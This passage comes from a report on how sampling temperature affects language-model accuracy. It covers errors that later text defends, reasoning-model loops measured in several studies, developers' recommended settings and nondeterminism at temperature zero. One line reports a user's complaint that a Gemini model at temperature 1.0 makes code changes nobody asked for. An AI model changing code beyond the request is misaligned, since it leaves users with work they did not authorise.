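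Most of the errors involved cloud services that the person had never used. In one case, the model replaced two Amazon products with Microsoft ones in the description of a job at a company that used only Amazon's. The researchers had written several of the job advertisements to provoke such errors by asking for experience with particular services. Such a request probably makes the model more likely to produce the false term, and lowering the temperature can't remove an error that the prompt has made the most probable output.

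### Why the studies disagree

The choice of questions explains much of the disagreement. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* measured only the correct answers that randomness made wrong, while Roig and Pan and colleagues measured the net change, which also counts the wrong answers that randomness made right. In a confident model, few answers change in either direction, and the changes partly cancel out.

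The studies also differ in temperature range, with the first going up to 2.0 and the other two stopping at 1.0. Raising the temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more probable than they are in the model's original distribution, which lowers accuracy even when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. In the earlier example of a well-known fact, the share of correct answers fell from 90% at a temperature of 1 to 23% at 2. Accuracy can therefore fall steeply over the whole range while barely changing below 1.

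Sampling affects some tasks more than others. In a five-token answer from memory, a single badly sampled token can make the answer wrong, and the model has no room to correct it. A document in the input usually makes the right answer much more probable, which may be why most of the differences Roig found were so small. Results varied more on the aggregation questions, which need several steps.

The effect of model size is less consistent. In the 2025 study, larger models generally lost less accuracy as temperature rose. Pan and colleagues, who found that temperature had almost no effect, tested only models with more than 30 billion parameters in total. But one of the largest differences Roig found was in the biggest Llama model, which has 405 billion parameters.

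The 2025 study's own robustness score also shows that the model family can matter more than size. The score combines two quantities. H is the entropy of the answer at T = 0, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and t is the lowest temperature at which fewer than half of the ten samples are correct. In its simplest form the score is

(f + 1)/(f + 2), where f = (1 − H)(t + 1) − H/(t + 1)

A fact scores higher if the model is confident about it and keeps giving it at higher temperatures. It gets the full score of 1 if the model keeps giving it at temperatures up to 2.0. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 0.855, higher than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 0.812. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had the highest average, 0.935, just ahead of GPT-4o-mini.

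For an instruction-tuned model answering factual questions, T = 0 is a reasonable default within the range 0 to 1, with an expected gain in accuracy of perhaps one or two points. Anyone working with very long documents should also check how often the output fails to end.

### When later text defends an early error

In a longer answer, one wrong token can lead to further errors, as in the first section's example of the lawyer whose biography called him a doctor.

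Suppose that someone asks whether the bridge opened before 1932, and that it really opened in 1933. If the question were simply "When did it open?", the model would give 1933 a probability of 0.6 and 1931 a probability of 0.4, so greedy decoding would be right. But the question invites a yes or a no first, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55, perhaps because that is the more common answer to questions of this kind. (The numbers are again invented.) The steps are then as follows:

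1. Greedy decoding emits "Yes".
2. The model computes the next probabilities as if "Yes" were correct. Explanations in its training text nearly always agree with the answer they follow, so the probability of 1931 rises from 0.4 to 0.95.
3. Greedy decoding emits "it opened in 1931", a false reason for a false answer.
4. Any further details have to fit both statements, and they make the answer look better supported than it is.

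The model would have given the correct year if it had generated the year first. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict can therefore help, because the model then has to fit its verdict to the evidence instead of choosing evidence to fit the verdict.

A lower temperature prevents some of these chains by making an improbable false start less likely. But if the false start is the more probable option, a lower temperature makes it more common and makes the model less likely to correct it. Suppose that at T = 1 there is a 5% chance that the answer continues after "Yes" with the correct year, contradicting the "Yes". That chance falls to 0.3% at T = 0.5 and to zero at T = 0.

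Pan and colleagues report an answer that looks like this kind of defence. They asked Qwen3.5-4B when Marilyn Monroe died. Sources give both 4 and 5 August 1962. With its reasoning mode on, the model answered 5 August and added that "no reputable sources report a conflicting calendar date". With reasoning off, it mentioned both dates, so it was able to produce 4 August. The example doesn't prove that the first date caused the denial, but a model continuing a text that had already settled on one date would be likely to produce such a denial. The example also shows that written-out reasoning doesn't always prevent the problem.

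Freeman and colleagues describe a similar failure in a system their company used to analyse incidents. When one model handled several parts of an analysis in a single reply, a mistake in an early part carried over into later ones, producing a coherent but wrong report. They didn't measure how often this happened.

A common way to estimate the accuracy of a whole list assumes that errors in its items are independent. If each of ten items is correct with a probability of 0.9, the whole list is then correct with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. But if all ten items depend on one early assumption that is right 90% of the time, and they are all correct when it is right and all wrong when it isn't, the whole list is correct 90% of the time. The average accuracy per item is 90% in both cases. At T = 0 the decoder makes the same assumption whenever it gets the same prompt, so running it again won't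 reveal that the assumption is wrong.

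## Endless loops, reasoning models and the settings developers recommend, 2025 to 2026

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought, often thousands of tokens, before it answers. In the chain it can try an approach, find a fault and start again, which helps with hard problems. But with greedy decoding, the extra tokens also mean thousands more chances to get stuck in a loop. A looping model usually runs to its token limit, so the user waits, pays for the output and gets no answer. The loops Roig counted were mostly in answers about very long documents, but a reasoning model can loop after a prompt of a few lines.

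Developers therefore tend to warn users of reasoning models against setting the temperature to 0, although many people choose 0 for factual work. Several developers have removed the temperature setting.

### How often reasoning models loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. They drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

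| Model | Looping responses at T = 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Every reasoning model tested looped at low temperatures, and looping largely disappeared at higher ones. Within a family, smaller models looped more. Harder problems also caused more loops in most models. For OpenThinker3 1.5B, the looping rate at temperature 0 was 51% on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest.

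Developers trained the first three models in the table by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from reasoning text generated by a larger "teacher". QwQ-32B was the teacher of OpenThinker3. A student that learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a test designed to provoke loops. It has 700 problems of seven kinds, including long division, square roots, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. The researchers distinguish numerical loops, in which digits repeat, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat. The table gives the percentage of responses with each kind of loop. The open models ran at a setting the researchers call balanced, and Gemini and Claude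 ran at their default settings.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 17.1 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 19.1 | 37.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 14.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 22.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 26.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 24.8 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0 | 0.3 |
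| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4 | 0.3 |

Numerical loops are about as common in ordinary instruction-tuned models as in reasoning models, but statement loops occur mainly in reasoning models, especially distilled ones.

Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size. This seems to contradict the earlier study, but their figures suggest that the two findings may be compatible. In both families in the table, statement loops become rarer as the models grow. Total looping also falls with size in the distilled models, but in Qwen3 numerical loops become more common, so the total doesn't show the decline in statement loops. The AIME loops that Pipis and colleagues describe in detail were repeated statements, and both studies suggest that larger models produce fewer of these.

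LoopBench rates are a poor guide to how often models loop in everyday use, because Duan and colleagues chose tasks that cause loops. At their balanced setting, the distilled 32B model looped on two of the 30 AIME problems from 2025.

### Two ways to get stuck

One of the loops that Pipis and colleagues examined came from a problem about sorting letters into two-letter words. OpenThinker3 1.5B began sensibly and then kept restating that each word is a pair of letters in alphabetical order. When the researchers gave QwQ-32B the same text up to that point and let it continue with greedy decoding, it made progress. They suggest that the small model avoids a difficult step by repeating an easy one:

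1. At some point in the reasoning, the teacher usually takes a step that makes progress and sometimes goes back to something it has already written.
2. The student can't tell which of several possible steps is the right one, so it divides their probability among all of them.
3. Going back is easy to learn, so it keeps its full probability and is now the single most probable option.
4. Greedy decoding goes back. The student soon reaches the same point and does the same again.

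They reproduced this with small networks trained to find a path through a diagram. The path starts at a junction with five branches, only one of which leads to the goal. The training examples took the right branch with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. A network that can't distinguish the branches gives each a probability of 0.14, so greedy decoding always returns to the start. In the experiment, greedy decoding reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, while picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%.

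In a second loop, on a problem about numbers divisible by 22, the model made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several times. Pipis and colleagues connect this to errors that persist over time. In another version of the diagram task, the training examples chose all five branches equally often. The trained network gave one or two of them a slightly higher probability, and these tended to be the same ones each time it returned to the junction. Greedy decoding always chose the most probable branch, and the network reached the goal in 44% of cases.

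Once a model starts repeating text, the feedback loop that Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2 makes it harder for the model to stop. In the diagram task, adding one looping example per thousand to the training data was enough to produce this effect.

Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram is far simpler than a mathematics problem. They also had to retrain some of the small networks after a reader found an error in their code, though the main conclusions did not change. The comparison between students and teachers doesn't depend on those networks and is the stronger evidence.

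Duan and colleagues examined the internal states of two models as loops formed. The models repeated the same few ideas in different words before they began to repeat sentences word for word. In this early phase, unusually many sentences began with words such as "But" or "Wait", often because the model couldn't solve the problem and kept retrying. When exact repetition started, the entropy of the next token dropped almost to zero. Duan and colleagues therefore propose another remedy, a warning system that monitors the model's internal state to allow intervention before the loop sets in.

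### What a higher temperature repairs

The first diagram task shows what temperature can and can't do. Using the probabilities of 0.3 for going back and 0.14 for each branch, the temperature formula gives the following:

| Temperature | Back to the start | Right branch | The four wrong branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 81% | 4% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 30% | 14% | 56% |

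A higher temperature gets the network away from the junction, but the network hasn't learned which branch is right, so at every temperature above zero it is four times as likely to take a wrong branch as the right one.

The network can succeed only by trying branches and backtracking. Pipis and colleagues therefore trained another network on examples that sometimes took a wrong branch first. At T = 1, this network reached the goal about 72% of the time, whereas a perfect learner would nearly always reach it within the same limit. Its paths were also 2.7 times as long. The real models behaved similarly. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students hardly looped but still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap for this kind of error.

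The stopgap of raising the temperature works well when the errors are small. In the version with five equally good branches, every temperature tested above zero raised success from 44% to about 99%, and at T = 1 the paths were no longer than the teacher's. Changing the training examples to slightly favour branches not yet visited worked even better, and greedy decoding then reached the goal every time.

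Numerical loops are harder to prevent by raising the temperature, and Duan and colleagues found that they persisted even at T = 1.0. Citing earlier work, they argue that users face a trade-off because a higher temperature often makes reasoning less accurate. Newer measurements don't fit that claim well, at least up to T = 1. In the AutoDeco experiments described earlier, three of four newer models did better on GPQA with plain sampling than with greedy decoding, and the differences on MMLU-Pro were small. Loops may partly explain why greedy decoding did worse, because a response that never ends counts as wrong even if the model could have answered correctly.

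### What developers recommend

Most developers of reasoning models recommend a temperature between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which cites papers from DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI. According to the paper, the advice is meant to avoid loops and let the model explore different lines of reasoning. Pipis and colleagues cite the model pages of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as examples of this advice.

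The next table summarises developers' own documentation for particular models. The sources are Qwen's notes for Qwen3, Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* and its notice on newer Flash models, and Anthropic's *Migration guide* and its earlier migration guide for Claude 4.5.

| Model | Advice or rule | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, thinking mode (2025) | T = 0.6, p = 0.95, k = 20, no greedy decoding | Greedy decoding can cause worse performance and endless repetition |
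| Gemini 3 | Keep T at 1.0 | Its reasoning is optimised for 1.0, and lower values may cause loops or worse results |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite (July 2026) | Temperature, p and k have no effect | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Temperature or p, but not both | None |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and Opus 5 | Any value except the default causes an error | None |

Google's guide for Gemini 3 recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values can cause problems, particularly in complex mathematics. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* later tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and top-k from all requests to Gemini 3 models. From Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards, the models ignore these settings, and Google plans for later models to reject requests that contain them. techdevnotes (2026), a log of changes to developer documentation,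 dates this change to 21 July 2026. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* confirms that this model also ignores the settings.

Anthropic let developers set either temperature or top-p for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it removed both settings from the Opus line with Opus 4.7, which AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists as launched on 16 April 2026. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, reports the same change for Claude Sonnet 5. OpenRouter ignores these settings, whereas Anthropic's own system would reject them for Opus. Developers using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 have reported errors when they set temperature or top-p with reasoning switched on.

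Preventing loops is a plausible unstated reason, since Google had already warned about them, but this is a guess. Another possible reason is that a fixed decoder is easier to test and support.

Some users report that the recommended settings don't always work. One developer's post, *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, reports endless reasoning in 3% to 5% of requests when more than a hundred are sent at once. In *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, a thread on an NVIDIA forum, a user describes loops at every setting they tried, including the recommended one. Many of the versions they tried were quantized, which may have contributed. *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip* disputes Google's advice to use a temperature of 1.0, complaining that the model then makes code changes nobody asked for. None of these posts includes a controlled comparison, so they show only that some users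 are dissatisfied with the advice.

The advice can be unclear. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, PhilippeEiffel noticed that two sections of the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B model page recommend different settings, so two people could both follow the page and decode with different settings.

### Does reinforcement learning explain the warnings?

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The training program samples several solutions to a problem, checks the answers, and makes the tokens of successful solutions more probable, so the model learns almost entirely from sampled text.

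Greedy text is very different from the sampled text used in training. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.9 at every step. The chance that a sampled solution of 1,000 tokens contains only top tokens is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴⁶, so training will never include one. When a sampled solution loops, it earns no reward and training makes it less likely, but training has no opportunity to discourage a loop that appears only under greedy decoding.

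This account is plausible, and it fits Google's statement that Gemini 3's reasoning is optimised for a temperature of 1.0. But Google doesn't say how it optimised the reasoning, and the measurements offer only limited support. Pipis and colleagues compared Phi-4-reasoning, a distilled model, with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a version with a little additional reinforcement learning, and found that both looped about equally often. The extra training didn't remove the loops, as the account predicts, but it didn't create them either.

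The distilled students are harder to explain this way. They learned by imitating written examples, without reinforcement learning, yet some of them looped far more than QwQ-32B, which was trained with it. The teacher's examples were also sampled text, but people don't write greedy text either. Extending the account to cover training on such examples would therefore make it apply to every language model, and it then couldn't explain why reasoning models loop more than their instruction-tuned counterparts.

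Training on sampled text probably contributes to looping, but there is better evidence for errors in learning. Researchers could test the role of sampled text directly by training copies of one model with reinforcement learning at different sampling temperatures and comparing how often each loops at T = 0. Neither of the two looping studies reports such a test.

### Why T = 0 can give different answers

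Many people set the temperature to 0 to get the same output every time. Greedy decoding should provide this in theory, since it involves no random draw, but in practice it often doesn't. According to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), a blog post for developers, Anthropic states that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on its models.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but each logit comes from a very large number of additions.

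The order of those additions can depend on other users. To save time, a server processes requests in batches, and the chip may divide up the sums differently for a batch of 3 than for a batch of 30. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different logits when the server is busy than when it is quiet. Different chips or software versions can have the same effect.

The difference is usually too small to matter. But if 1932 and 1931 are almost tied, it can reverse their order, and greedy decoding picks the other year. All later probabilities depend on that choice, so the two texts may have little in common after that.

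Rounding is more likely to change a model's output when the reasoning is long. If, hypothetically, rounding changed the chosen token once in 10,000 steps, it would change a 30-token answer in 0.3% of runs and a 30,000-token chain of thought in 95%.

In Roig's study, one Qwen model's fabrication rate at T = 0 differed between two servers of the same type. Rounding is a likely cause, though the study doesn't establish it.

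Some developers now suggest other ways to get consistent output. Google recommends putting explicit rules for the task in a system instruction, which accompanies every prompt. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, it also suggests adjusting how much the model reasons or prescribing a format for the answer. These measures can make answers more alike in form. In the bridge example, requiring a four-digit year would remove the odd tokens, but a sampler at T = 1 would still choose among four different years.

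Repeatable output isn't necessarily accurate. A program can make sampling repeatable by starting its random number generator from the same value, or seed, each time, provided that the logits don't change. At T = 1 with a fixed seed, the model would give the same year for the bridge in every run. Over many such questions, it would still be right no more often than when sampling without a fixed seed, and less often than with greedy decoding, even if rounding occasionally changed a greedy answer. Repeatability does make it easier to find software faults and check published results.

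### Error rates without known settings

A measured error rate depends on the decoder as well as the model, so a single figure for the model means little. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model, for example, has a looping rate of 37% on AIME problems at T = 0 and close to zero at higher temperatures. Companies that offer chat assistants often don't disclose the temperature or truncation rule they use, and they can change either without telling users.

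Differences in decoding settings also complicate comparisons between open and proprietary models. On LoopBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 looped far less than the open models. They may well be more stable, but part of the gap could come from decoding, because they ran at their developers' default settings while the open models ran at a setting the researchers chose.

Everyone who tests Claude Opus 5 through Anthropic's own service has to use the default temperature, top-p and top-k, which removes one source of confusion. But fixed settings also prevent outside researchers from repeating Pan and colleagues' comparison of T = 0 with T = 1 on Opus 5 or Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they can't check whether temperature matters as little for those models.
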